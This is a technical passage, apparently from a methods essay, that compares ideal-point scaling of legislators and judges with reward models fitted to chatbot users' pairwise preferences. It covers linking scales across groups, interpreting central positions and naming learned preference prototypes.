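The congressional studies also suggest two checks on a fitted reward model. The first is to report the gain from each extra prototype by topic, since a small overall gain can hide a large one on a few prompts. The second is to copy the within-party analysis by fitting the model separately to groups of users. If users divide mainly over answer length, a developer can fit it once to those who like long answers and once to those who like short ones, and see whether more prototypes help within each group.

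### Two legislatures with the same scores

When two groups face different questions, their positions may not be comparable. Suppose the North and the South each have a three-member legislature, and all six members' true positions lie on one left–right line. Each member votes for the nearer of two policies, and yea is always a vote for the policy further to the right. The North's two bills divide yea voters from nay voters at −2.5 and −1.5, and the South's two bills divide them at 1.5 and 2.5.

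| Member | True position | First bill | Second bill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | −3 | Nay | Nay | −1 |
| North 2 | −2 | Yea | Nay | 0 |
| North 3 | −1 | Yea | Yea | 1 |
| South 1 | 1 | Nay | Nay | −1 |
| South 2 | 2 | Yea | Nay | 0 |
| South 3 | 3 | Yea | Yea | 1 |

The two voting records are identical, so any method that uses only the votes and centres each chamber on zero gives both chambers the same scores. The two middle members are four units apart, but a reader could conclude from these scores that they are equally moderate. The scores would also be the same if the North's members were divided over taxes and the South's over language rights.

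Poole and colleagues warn that W-NOMINATE cannot place members of the first Senate (1789) and the 109th (2005) in one space, because no senator served in both. Combining the two Senates in one dataset does not solve this problem.

To join two one-dimensional scales, we need to know how far to shift one of them and how much to stretch it. A pair of anchors fixes the same two quantities within a single chamber. When joining scales, the shift and stretch can come from three sources.

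One way to put two legislatures on a common scale is to use members who serve in both. If two such members hold different positions and don't change their views, matching their two sets of scores gives the shift and stretch needed to convert one scale to the other.

Shared items can also link the two chambers. Suppose both legislatures vote on a bill that divides at 0. All three northerners vote nay and all three southerners vote yea, which shows that the South is further right but not by how much. An analyst who scaled the chambers separately would lose even this evidence, because the software drops unanimous votes. A shared bill is more informative if it also splits each chamber.

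The remaining option is to make an assumption, for example that the bills divide legislators at the same average position in both legislatures. That assumption is false here, and it gives the two legislatures identical scores.

### Bridges between institutions

The widely used Martin–Quinn scores for US Supreme Court justices make an assumption of this last type, namely that each year's cases divide the justices at positions drawn from the same distribution. According to these scores, the Court moved sharply to the right in the early 1970s and reached a conservative peak at about the time it legalised abortion and struck down the death penalty. Bailey (2021), in *Bridge Ideal Points*, argues more convincingly that the Court did move to the right but was still fairly liberal, and that it looked conservative because its cases had become more liberal.

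Bailey (2007), in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions*, had introduced a method for placing presidents, members of Congress and justices on one scale. It relies on occasions when someone takes a position on a question from another institution or period. The 2021 version of the data contains these links:

| Who took a position | On what | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | Supreme Court cases | 42,415 |
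| Justices | Earlier cases | 2,380 |
| Presidents | Roll calls in Congress | 1,320 |
| Presidents | Supreme Court cases | 681 |

Bailey also uses 637 judgments about the order of two votes or cases on the scale. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, for instance, extended the act of 1964, so its dividing line must lie further to the left. Anyone who supported the stronger law should also have supported the weaker one.

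A bridge between two datasets helps only if the axis means the same thing in both. Bailey therefore limits the data mostly to race, crime and culture. Segregationist senators such as James Eastland and Richard Russell look like moderates on NOMINATE's first dimension, which largely reflected party loyalty between 1950 and 1980. It places Susan Collins, a moderate Republican who served decades later, slightly to their right, which makes no sense as a comparison of their views on civil rights.

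The 50 state legislatures pose the same problem as the North and the South. Shor, Berry and McCarty (2007) linked them through state legislators who later served in Congress. This assumes that legislators' positions don't change when they move to Congress. If they all shifted 0.5 to the right on entering Congress, the method would place every state legislature 0.5 too far right. Shor and McCarty (2011), in *The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures*, instead linked the states to each other and to Congress through a survey that candidates for state legislatures answered repeatedly. Because candidates answer the same questions, they provide a link without changing chambers, but the method assumes that their answers reflect the same positions as their votes.

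### Citizens and legislators on one scale

A common scale matters most when researchers ask whether politicians represent the public. Bafumi and Herron concluded that the median American voter was not well represented just before the elections they studied. Researchers usually ask survey respondents how they would vote on bills that Congress has considered, and then fit one model to both the respondents' answers and the legislators' votes.

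A bill and a survey question about it may divide people at different points. Suppose that citizens divide at 0 on the question, while legislators, who also face pressure from party leaders, divide at 1 on the bill. The combined model allows only one dividing line. With 10,000 citizens and 535 legislators, it will put the line near 0. A legislator at 0.5 who voted nay then appears to be on the wrong side, so the model moves that legislator to the left. If the researchers had surveyed only 100 citizens, the line would be close to 1 and the legislator would stay at 0.5. The legislator's estimated position therefore depends on the size of the survey, even when the votes are the same.

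Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, cite Stephen Jessee (2016) for the point that simple pooling gives biased estimates when the sources contain different amounts of data and information. They add, citing Jeffrey Lewis and Chris Tausanovitch among others, that the problem is especially serious when the sources cover different populations. One check is to fit a second model in which citizens and legislators have separate dividing lines on some questions. If this model predicts new answers clearly better, those questions do not work the same way for both groups and cannot link them. The model still needs a common line on other questions to connect the two scales.

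Researchers now estimate the positions of congressional candidates from roll calls, donations, campaign websites and social media posts. Meisels and colleagues combine the finished estimates from these sources instead of pooling the underlying data. For each source, their method computes the distance between every pair of candidates. It then looks for the one set of positions whose distances best match those from all the sources, allowing each source its own scale factor. Shifting or reversing a source's scale doesn't change the distances, so the arbitrary choice of zero point and direction doesn't affect the result.

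This is a sensible way to find what several measures have in common, but the measures need to overlap in the candidates they cover. The method compares two candidates directly only if they appear in the same source. If one source covered only the North and another only the South, we could shift all the northern candidates together by any distance along the line without changing the fit.

Agreement between sources can also be misleading. Different measures of candidates' positions correlate very strongly when both parties are pooled, but only weakly within each party. Much of the overall agreement therefore arises because every source separates Democrats from Republicans.

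### Users who judge different prompts

Most chatbot users, like members of separate legislatures, judge different things. A programmer compares answers about code, while someone else compares drafts of condolence letters. PAL places both people in one space by applying the same map to every embedding, so any comparison between them depends entirely on that map.

Suppose the log odds of picking the longer of two responses are $u_i+t_k$, where $u_i$ is the user's taste for length and $t_k$ is the preference for length that all users share on topic $k$. If we know only that a programmer's log odds are −1 on code and a letter writer's are +1 on letters, the difference could come from the users' tastes, the topics, or both, and each explanation fits equally well.

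| Explanation | Programmer's taste | Writer's taste | Effect of code | Effect of letters | Chance that the programmer picks a longer letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes differ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| Topics differ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 73% |
| Some of each | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The two users have opposite tastes under the first explanation and the same taste under the second, where everyone likes short code and long letters. PAL-A can represent either, because its embedding covers the prompt as well as the response. More comparisons of the same type from these two people cannot distinguish between the explanations.

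To see the general condition, we can draw a dot for each user and each topic, with a line from each user to every topic they have judged. If the drawing has separate pieces, we can add a constant to the taste of every user in one piece and subtract it from the effect of every topic in that piece without changing any prediction. If the drawing is connected, only one constant is free for the whole dataset, and it does not affect comparisons between users.

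In a large dataset, some users will ask about both code and letters, so the drawing will usually be connected. But the links may be weak. Comparing programmers with letter writers then depends on a small group of people who do both, each of whom may have made only a few choices on either topic. It also requires that a person's taste for length carry over from one topic to another.

A real reward model has no list of topics. The network must infer from the embeddings which prompts are similar, so it may connect two topics even if no user has judged both. That connection is an assumption about the map, and it serves the same purpose as assuming that two legislatures' bills divide their members at the same average position.

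### A common set of comparisons

In the most direct test, the developer would ask every user to judge the same small set of response pairs, as well as responses to their own prompts. The developer would estimate each user's position only from judgments on their own prompts, then use it to predict their answers on the common pairs. If the predictions are clearly better than guessing the most popular answer for each pair, the positions contain information about users' preferences that applies across topics.

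A failure could mean that the map is wrong or that people want different things on different topics. To distinguish these causes, the developer could include some common pairs on the same topics as the user's own prompts. If the model predicts those pairs well and the other common pairs badly, either the user's taste or the map's representation of it does not carry over between topics, and a single position is a poor summary of that user.

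PRISM has no such set. Its participants wrote their own prompts and rated the responses they received, so different people rarely judged the same pair. They also answered a common survey about what they value in a language model. Developers could use the survey as a link, as Shor and McCarty did with candidates, but they would have to assume that what people say they value matches what they choose.

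Other datasets have shared items. Several annotators judged each pair in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, and Community Notes contributors rate notes from a common pool. Shared items show how people's positions differ only if people disagree about some of them, and Pick-a-Pic users rarely disagreed.

Judging common pairs takes up users' time, which matters when many users supply only a few comparisons. However, users do not all need to judge the same pairs. One group could judge sets A and B, another B and C, and a third C and D, and the shared sets would connect all three groups. A pilot study could identify pairs that divide people. These pairs should cover several kinds of difference, because ten pairs that differ only in length would put users on a common scale only for length.

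## What a position means

A common scale shows who is to the left of whom, but a position on it can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a fitted model places a senator at 0.8. The weakest claim is that this number summarizes her votes, meaning that it reproduces them when combined with each bill's parameters. A stronger claim is that the number explains her votes because it measures an outlook that causes them. The strongest is that it represents what she values, so she would choose a law at 0.8 if the decision were hers alone. A good fit to the votes supports only the first claim.

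### Votes that depart from preferences

A senator's votes can differ from her preferences when party leaders press her to follow the party line. Suppose the leaders press hardest on the bills that divide the chamber most sharply, so that the pressure on bill $j$ adds $\delta\beta_j$ to the quadratic model. Then

$$P(\text{yea})=\Phi(\beta_jx_i-\alpha_j+\delta\beta_j)=\Phi\bigl(\beta_j(x_i+\delta)-\alpha_j\bigr).$$

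If her own ideal point is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.6, she votes like an unpressured senator at 0.8. The fitted position summarises her votes perfectly but places her views too far to the right. It would also predict her votes badly if the pressure stopped, for example in a secret ballot. An analyst could look for pressure by comparing close votes, on which leaders have the most reason to apply it, with lopsided ones. This comparison works only if members' own views affect both kinds of vote equally.

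Some votes are strategic. In November 2021, six progressive House Democrats known as "the Squad" joined conservative Republicans in voting against a bipartisan infrastructure bill. According to Seo and colleagues, the six wanted to keep their leverage for a larger package that covered childcare, health care and climate. A member could vote this way and still prefer the infrastructure bill to no bill.

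The main axis estimated for a whole chamber can also reflect something other than policy views. Sosa, Luque and Valero (2025), in *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia*, estimated the positions of 147 Colombian senators from 136 votes between 2006 and 2010. The axis separated the governing coalition from the opposition, independents and minority representatives. It did not match a left–right division, so it would be a mistake to read the senators' positions as left or right.

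### What judges' scores describe

Scholars of courts have discussed these limits at length, partly because many lawyers doubt that judges vote according to their politics. Ho and Quinn (2010), in *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes*, defend scores such as the Martin–Quinn scores, which Quinn helped devise, as clear descriptions of how justices' votes differ. They consider the scores useful even to readers who find the spatial theory of voting implausible. But a justice's place on the line may reflect a legal philosophy as much as a political one.

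Ho and Quinn also warn against treating the numbers as amounts. *Nino & Sonia* (2017) lists Martin–Quinn scores of 0.87 for John Roberts and 3.24 for Clarence Thomas. Thomas is further to the right, but the scores do not show that he is nearly four times as conservative.

The same article examines how often the justices voted consistently with their ideology, as measured by these scores, and acknowledges that critics could accuse it of "using votes to predict votes". A score computed from a set of votes will agree with most of those votes, whatever caused them. To explain the votes, a researcher needs a measure of ideology that is not derived from them.

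Votes can also hide disagreement. A judge may join a decision she dislikes to stay on good terms with colleagues or to avoid writing a dissent. *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* estimates the strength of these motives along with each judge's ideology, and finds that ideology affects votes much more than standard proxies suggest. According to the article, scholars use the term "judicial ideology" without agreeing on what it means, and judges' behaviour is often open to several interpretations.

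### How people reach the middle

Central positions are the hardest to interpret. A legislator at the far right must have voted with the right nearly all the time, but several different voting records can put a legislator in the middle.

Suppose a survey asks two questions about the minimum wage and two about immigration. In the table, the moderate rejects every extreme proposal, the erratic respondent answers at random, and the mixed respondent is far to the right on wages and far to the left on immigration.

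| Proposal | Cut-point | Moderate | Erratic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage to $20 | −2 | No | Yes | No |
| Lower the minimum wage to $5 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Admit everyone who applies to immigrate | −2 | No | No | Yes |
| Deport everyone without legal status | 2 | No | No | No |

Each respondent gives two conservative answers and two liberal ones. If the model uses a logistic curve with $\beta_j=1$ for every question, the best-fitting position depends only on the number of conservative answers, so all three respondents get a position of 0. That position fits the moderate much better than the other two, because the moderate's four answers have a joint probability of 0.60 under the model, compared with 0.01 for each of the other sets.

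The fit therefore identifies the moderate but does not distinguish the erratic respondent from the mixed one. Telling those two apart takes more questions on each subject, because the mixed respondent will keep giving conservative answers about wages while the erratic one will not. For legislators, Benjamin Lauderdale proposed in 2010 to estimate a separate error variance for each member, so that a member with an unpredictable record gets a large variance as well as a position.

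*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2022) tried to sort real survey respondents in this way. It used surveys from 2012 to 2018 with more than 280,000 respondents, and a smaller 2010 survey of 1,300 people with 133 policy questions. Its model assigns each respondent a probability of belonging to each of three types.

| Type | Probability of a yes to question $j$ |
|---|---|
| "Downsian", with a position $x_i$ on one line | $\Lambda(\beta_j(x_i-c_j))$ |
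| "Conversian", with views that do not fit the line | $\lambda_j$ |
| Inattentive | 0.5 |

Here $\Lambda$ is the logistic curve and $c_j$ is the cut-point. The second type takes its name from Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most Americans' opinions do not follow a single ideology. Fowler (2022) reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans have views that fit one ideology, and that most of these people are moderates.

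Fowler and colleagues checked the types against questions they had left out of the model. They also found that moderates' votes in House elections were four to five times as responsive to the candidates' ideologies as those of liberals and conservatives.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a letter also titled *"Moderates"*, argue that the model overcounts people who fit the line. A Downsian can be anywhere on the line, but all Conversians share the same probabilities $\lambda_j$, so they in effect occupy a single point. The Conversian type can describe libertarians, who are conservative on economic questions and liberal on social ones, or people with the opposite combination, but not both. The model has to assign everyone to a type, and most people who fit no type well are closer to the Downsian line than to the Conversian point, so it tends to count them as Downsians.

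In one simulation, 2,500 voters answered 100 questions on two related issues. Although one dimension described both groups equally badly, the model classified voters with one mixture of liberal and conservative views as Conversian and those with the opposite mixture as Downsian. It placed the Downsian group near the middle and so counted them as moderates.

Fowler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say the spatial model may summarise a person's answers better than the alternatives do, even if nobody's views match it literally, and they also report a version with two dimensions. But a model can describe someone better than two restrictive alternatives without describing them well, and only a good description would justify concluding that a person near the middle holds centrist views on each issue. Responsiveness to candidates does not distinguish a centrist from someone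 with mixed views either, because Fowler and colleagues found that people whose views do not fit the line also matter especially for how elections turn out.

A direct test would be to offer people an explicitly centrist policy and see whether they choose it. Broockman and Lauderdale point out that *Moderates* did not do this, and that in 2016 Broockman found voters rarely support such policies. The share of genuine moderates is therefore much less certain than the estimate of three-quarters suggests.

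A position leaves out stable opinions, even for people who fit the line. Fowler and colleagues cite evidence that a person's earlier answer to a question predicts their current answer better than their average ideology does.

### Opponents from both ends

An extremist's estimated position can also end up in the middle if she votes with the opposite extreme. Suppose the current law is at 0 and a bill would move it to −1. If a legislator at −3 votes against the bill because it does not go far enough, the quadratic model treats her vote as evidence that she is to the right of −0.5.

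Duck-Mayr and Montgomery address this problem in *Ends Against the Middle* (2023) with a model that psychometricians developed for surveys. It assumes four possible reactions to a bill: opposing it from the left, supporting it from the left, supporting it from the right and opposing it from the right. The voting record shows only yea or nay, so the model adds up the two ways of reaching each. If $d$ is the legislator's position minus the bill's, then

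$$P(\text{yea})=\frac{e^{\alpha(d-\tau)}+e^{\alpha(2d-\tau)}}{1+e^{\alpha(d-\tau)}+e^{\alpha(2d-\tau)}+e^{3\alpha d}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly position affects the vote, and a more negative $\tau$ widens the range of legislators who support the bill. The table uses $\alpha=2$ and $\tau=-1$, and $\sigma_j=1$ for the quadratic model.

| Legislator's position | Yea in the quadratic model | Yea in the four-reaction model |
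|---|---|---|
| −3 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| −2 | 99.9% | 53% |
| −1 | 84% | 88% |
| 0 | 16% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 12% |

In the four-reaction model, a nay vote is equally likely from legislators at −3 and at 1, so which end a legislator belongs to can be determined only from her other votes. This makes the model harder to fit, because the software has to search for several separate solutions. On Supreme Court votes, it took 42 minutes, compared with 15 for the standard method.

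Duck-Mayr and Montgomery fitted the quadratic and four-reaction models to 846 roll calls from the House in 2019–20. DW-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE that covers many Congresses, had ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez at about the 90th percentile of Democrats, just left of the chamber's median (Seo and colleagues cite a rank of 69 per cent). It also placed Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib on the conservative side of their party. The quadratic model made all four look moderate, but the four-reaction model placed them at the far left of the House. The next largest change was for Pramila Jayapal, who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

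Opposition to a bill can come from both ends of the line, as it did in an early 2019 House vote on averting a government shutdown. Republicans opposed the bill because it did not fund a border wall, and some liberal Democrats opposed it because it did not cut spending on border detention enough. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery estimate that support rose and then fell along the line on nearly 17 per cent of that House's roll calls. Across both chambers since 2007, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

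Overall fit improved only slightly. The geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave the actual votes was about 0.90 for both. A model can therefore misplace several well-known members by most of their party's width and still be almost as accurate on average.

Simulations by Duck-Mayr and Montgomery suggest that these votes do not simply reflect a second dimension, as defenders of standard scaling could object. When they simulated votes with two ordinary dimensions, their model recovered the first almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99, and did not misclassify the second as opposition from both ends. They concede that a second dimension of party loyalty could cause that error if loyalty declined towards the extremes. They also leave open why extreme members vote this way, which may be to advertise their principles to voters or to hold out for a better bill. In either case,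 the corrected position describes their voting more accurately, but a nay vote does not show that they preferred the existing law.

Seo and colleagues' method instead sets aside votes that fit badly. In the 2021–22 House, it moved Cori Bush from the 49th percentile, counting from the left, to the 1st. In the previous House, it moved the Republican Thomas Massie from the 76th to the 99th. The method treats protest votes as rare exceptions. That assumption is easier to defend when a few members rebel than in a chamber where up to a third of roll calls have opponents at both ideological extremes.

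A third approach bends the line into a circle, so that the two extremes can be neighbours. Suppose a moderate bill is at 0° and the nay option at 180°. Legislators at −120° and 120° are each 120° from the bill and 60° from the nay option, so both vote nay, while a centrist at 0° votes yea. Sosa and colleagues fitted both a circular model of this kind and the usual straight-line model to the Colombian Senate. The two models led to the same main conclusion, that the chamber was divided between the coalition and everyone else.

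On the Supreme Court, the justices' written opinions can show whether dissenters from both ends of the ideological scale had opposite reasons. In a 2015 case about a Maryland tax, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented because they rejected the constitutional doctrine that the majority applied. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan accepted the doctrine but thought the majority applied it too strictly. Under the standard model, the case appears almost unrelated to ideology. About a quarter of the 203 divided cases that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery studied had more than one dissent.

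### Chatbot users in the middle

The same ambiguity arises in reward models. Suppose responses lie on a line from brief to detailed, and three users each compare two pairs of responses, one pair at −1 and 1 and the other at 0 and 2. A moderate user's ideal point is always 0, an erratic user picks at random, and a third user's ideal point is −2 for code and 2 for letters. The table gives the probability that each user picks the briefer response under Schönemann and Wang's formula.

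| User | −1 or 1, code | −1 or 1, letters | 0 or 2, code | 0 or 2, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Erratic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Varies by topic | over 99% | under 1% | over 99% | 2% |

If a reward model fits one position per user to equal numbers of these comparisons, it places the moderate at 0, the erratic user at 0.5 and the third user at 0.49. The responses run from −1 to 2, so all three users seem to have middling tastes. However, the model serves only the moderate well. It will give the third user medium-length code and medium-length letters, though that user doesn't want medium length for either.

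PAL has no parameter for erratic choices when it places a new user. A separate multiplier for each user would help, since a value near zero would indicate that the position means little. But the multiplier would also be low for the user whose wishes vary by topic, even though that user is very consistent. To tell this user from an erratic one, a developer can repeat some questions, as Saravanan and colleagues do, and check the model's errors separately for each topic.

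Both checks need data that developers often lack. Fowler and colleagues needed at least 20 answers per person to classify people reliably, and many chatbot users provide far fewer comparisons.

PAL-B lets preferences depend on the prompt, but only in ways that its prototypes already contain. Suppose one prototype always favours detail and the other always favours brevity. A user who wants brief code and detailed letters gets half the weight on each prototype, and so does a user who wants detailed code and brief letters. If the prototypes point in exactly opposite directions, PAL-B gives every choice by either user a 50 per cent probability. This is Broockman and Lauderdale's problem, in which people with opposite mixtures of views end up at the same central point. Representing both users would take two more prototypes, one for each.

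### What pairwise comparison avoids

A serious problem with collecting a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses is that users can reject the same response for opposite reasons. If one user wants 100 words and another wants 900, they may both give a 300-word answer a thumbs-down. A pairwise comparison between a 100-word and a 300-word answer separates them, because the first user picks the shorter answer and the second picks the longer one.

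Duck-Mayr and Montgomery explain that when people have concave preferences, such as quadratic ones, and compare the two options with each other, the probability of a given choice either only rises or only falls as a person's position moves along the line. Legislators depart from this pattern when they judge a bill against something other than the existing law. Users comparing two responses could also depart from it, either by judging both against an ideal answer and picking almost at random if neither comes close, or by rejecting the better one in the hope of training the system to improve.

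Community Notes still has the problem, because volunteers rate one note at a time. In its formula, a rater's predicted rating is a linear function of the rater's position. If raters at both ends reject a note that those in the middle find helpful, no slope can fit the ratings. The model tends to give the note a position near zero and a low note term, as if it were simply a worse note.

Pairwise comparison doesn't solve the problem of users who choose erratically or whose wishes vary by topic. It also can't show why two users pick the same response. Given a short, blunt response and a long, polite one, two users may both pick the first, one for its length and the other for its tone. To separate these motives, a developer needs other pairs that vary length and tone independently.

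Strict instructions can affect annotators' choices much as party pressure affects legislators' votes. The fitted position then describes how an annotator does the job. It will predict the annotator's later choices under the same instructions, but it may poorly predict what they would want from a chatbot at home.

### Naming a prototype

A developer might name a prototype that favours mostly short responses "values brevity" or "busy professional". Either way, the developer is claiming more than that the prototype helps to predict choices, because the first name states a value and the second describes a type of person. Other sets of prototypes can fit the same choices equally well, so the developer first needs a rule for choosing which set to interpret.

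The named pattern should then reappear when the data change. Broockman and Lauderdale examined each survey in *Moderates* and found that the group that the paper labels Conversian leaned conservative in some years, liberal in others and towards the middle in the rest. To check for this, a developer can refit the model on different users, prompts and random seeds, match the prototypes by their predictions on a fixed set of pairs, and see whether the same users still get similar weights. Asking the same people again months later would show whether the preference lasts.

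A stable prototype can still be mislabeled, so the developer also needs evidence from outside the comparisons. *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn, 2023) distinguishes between measures of judges' preferences based on information from before any vote and measures based on the votes themselves. A survey that chatbot users complete before seeing any responses could serve as the first kind of measure. Users could also explain some of their choices in writing, as dissenting justices do.

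This evidence has to favour the proposed name over the alternatives. In Colombia, senators' party membership showed that the main axis was about the governing coalition. Such checks can be inconclusive. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery scored 2,621 people's answers about immigration with their own model and a standard one. The scores correlated with respondents' self-reported ideology at 0.627 and 0.618 respectively, a difference that gives little reason to prefer either measure.

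The most demanding test of an interpretation is whether it predicts new behaviour that other interpretations do not. If a prototype favours responses that are both short and blunt, more comparisons of short, blunt answers with long, polite ones will not show which quality matters. The developer can instead pair short, polite answers with long, blunt ones, and reword the answers in case the embedding reflects phrasing instead of content. If the interpretation "values brevity" is right, users with a high weight on the prototype should pick the short answers. They should also ask the chatbot to shorten its answers more often than other users do, including on topics the training data did not cover.

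A prototype can be called a type of person only if users also cluster around it. If users are spread evenly between two prototypes, the prototypes are only the ends of a range. The developer should also report how well the model predicts the choices of the users it assigns to each type, since a model that must sort everyone will assign a type even to people who fit none. Without this evidence, a safer label states only the prediction, such as "picks the shorter answer in 80 per cent of pairs".
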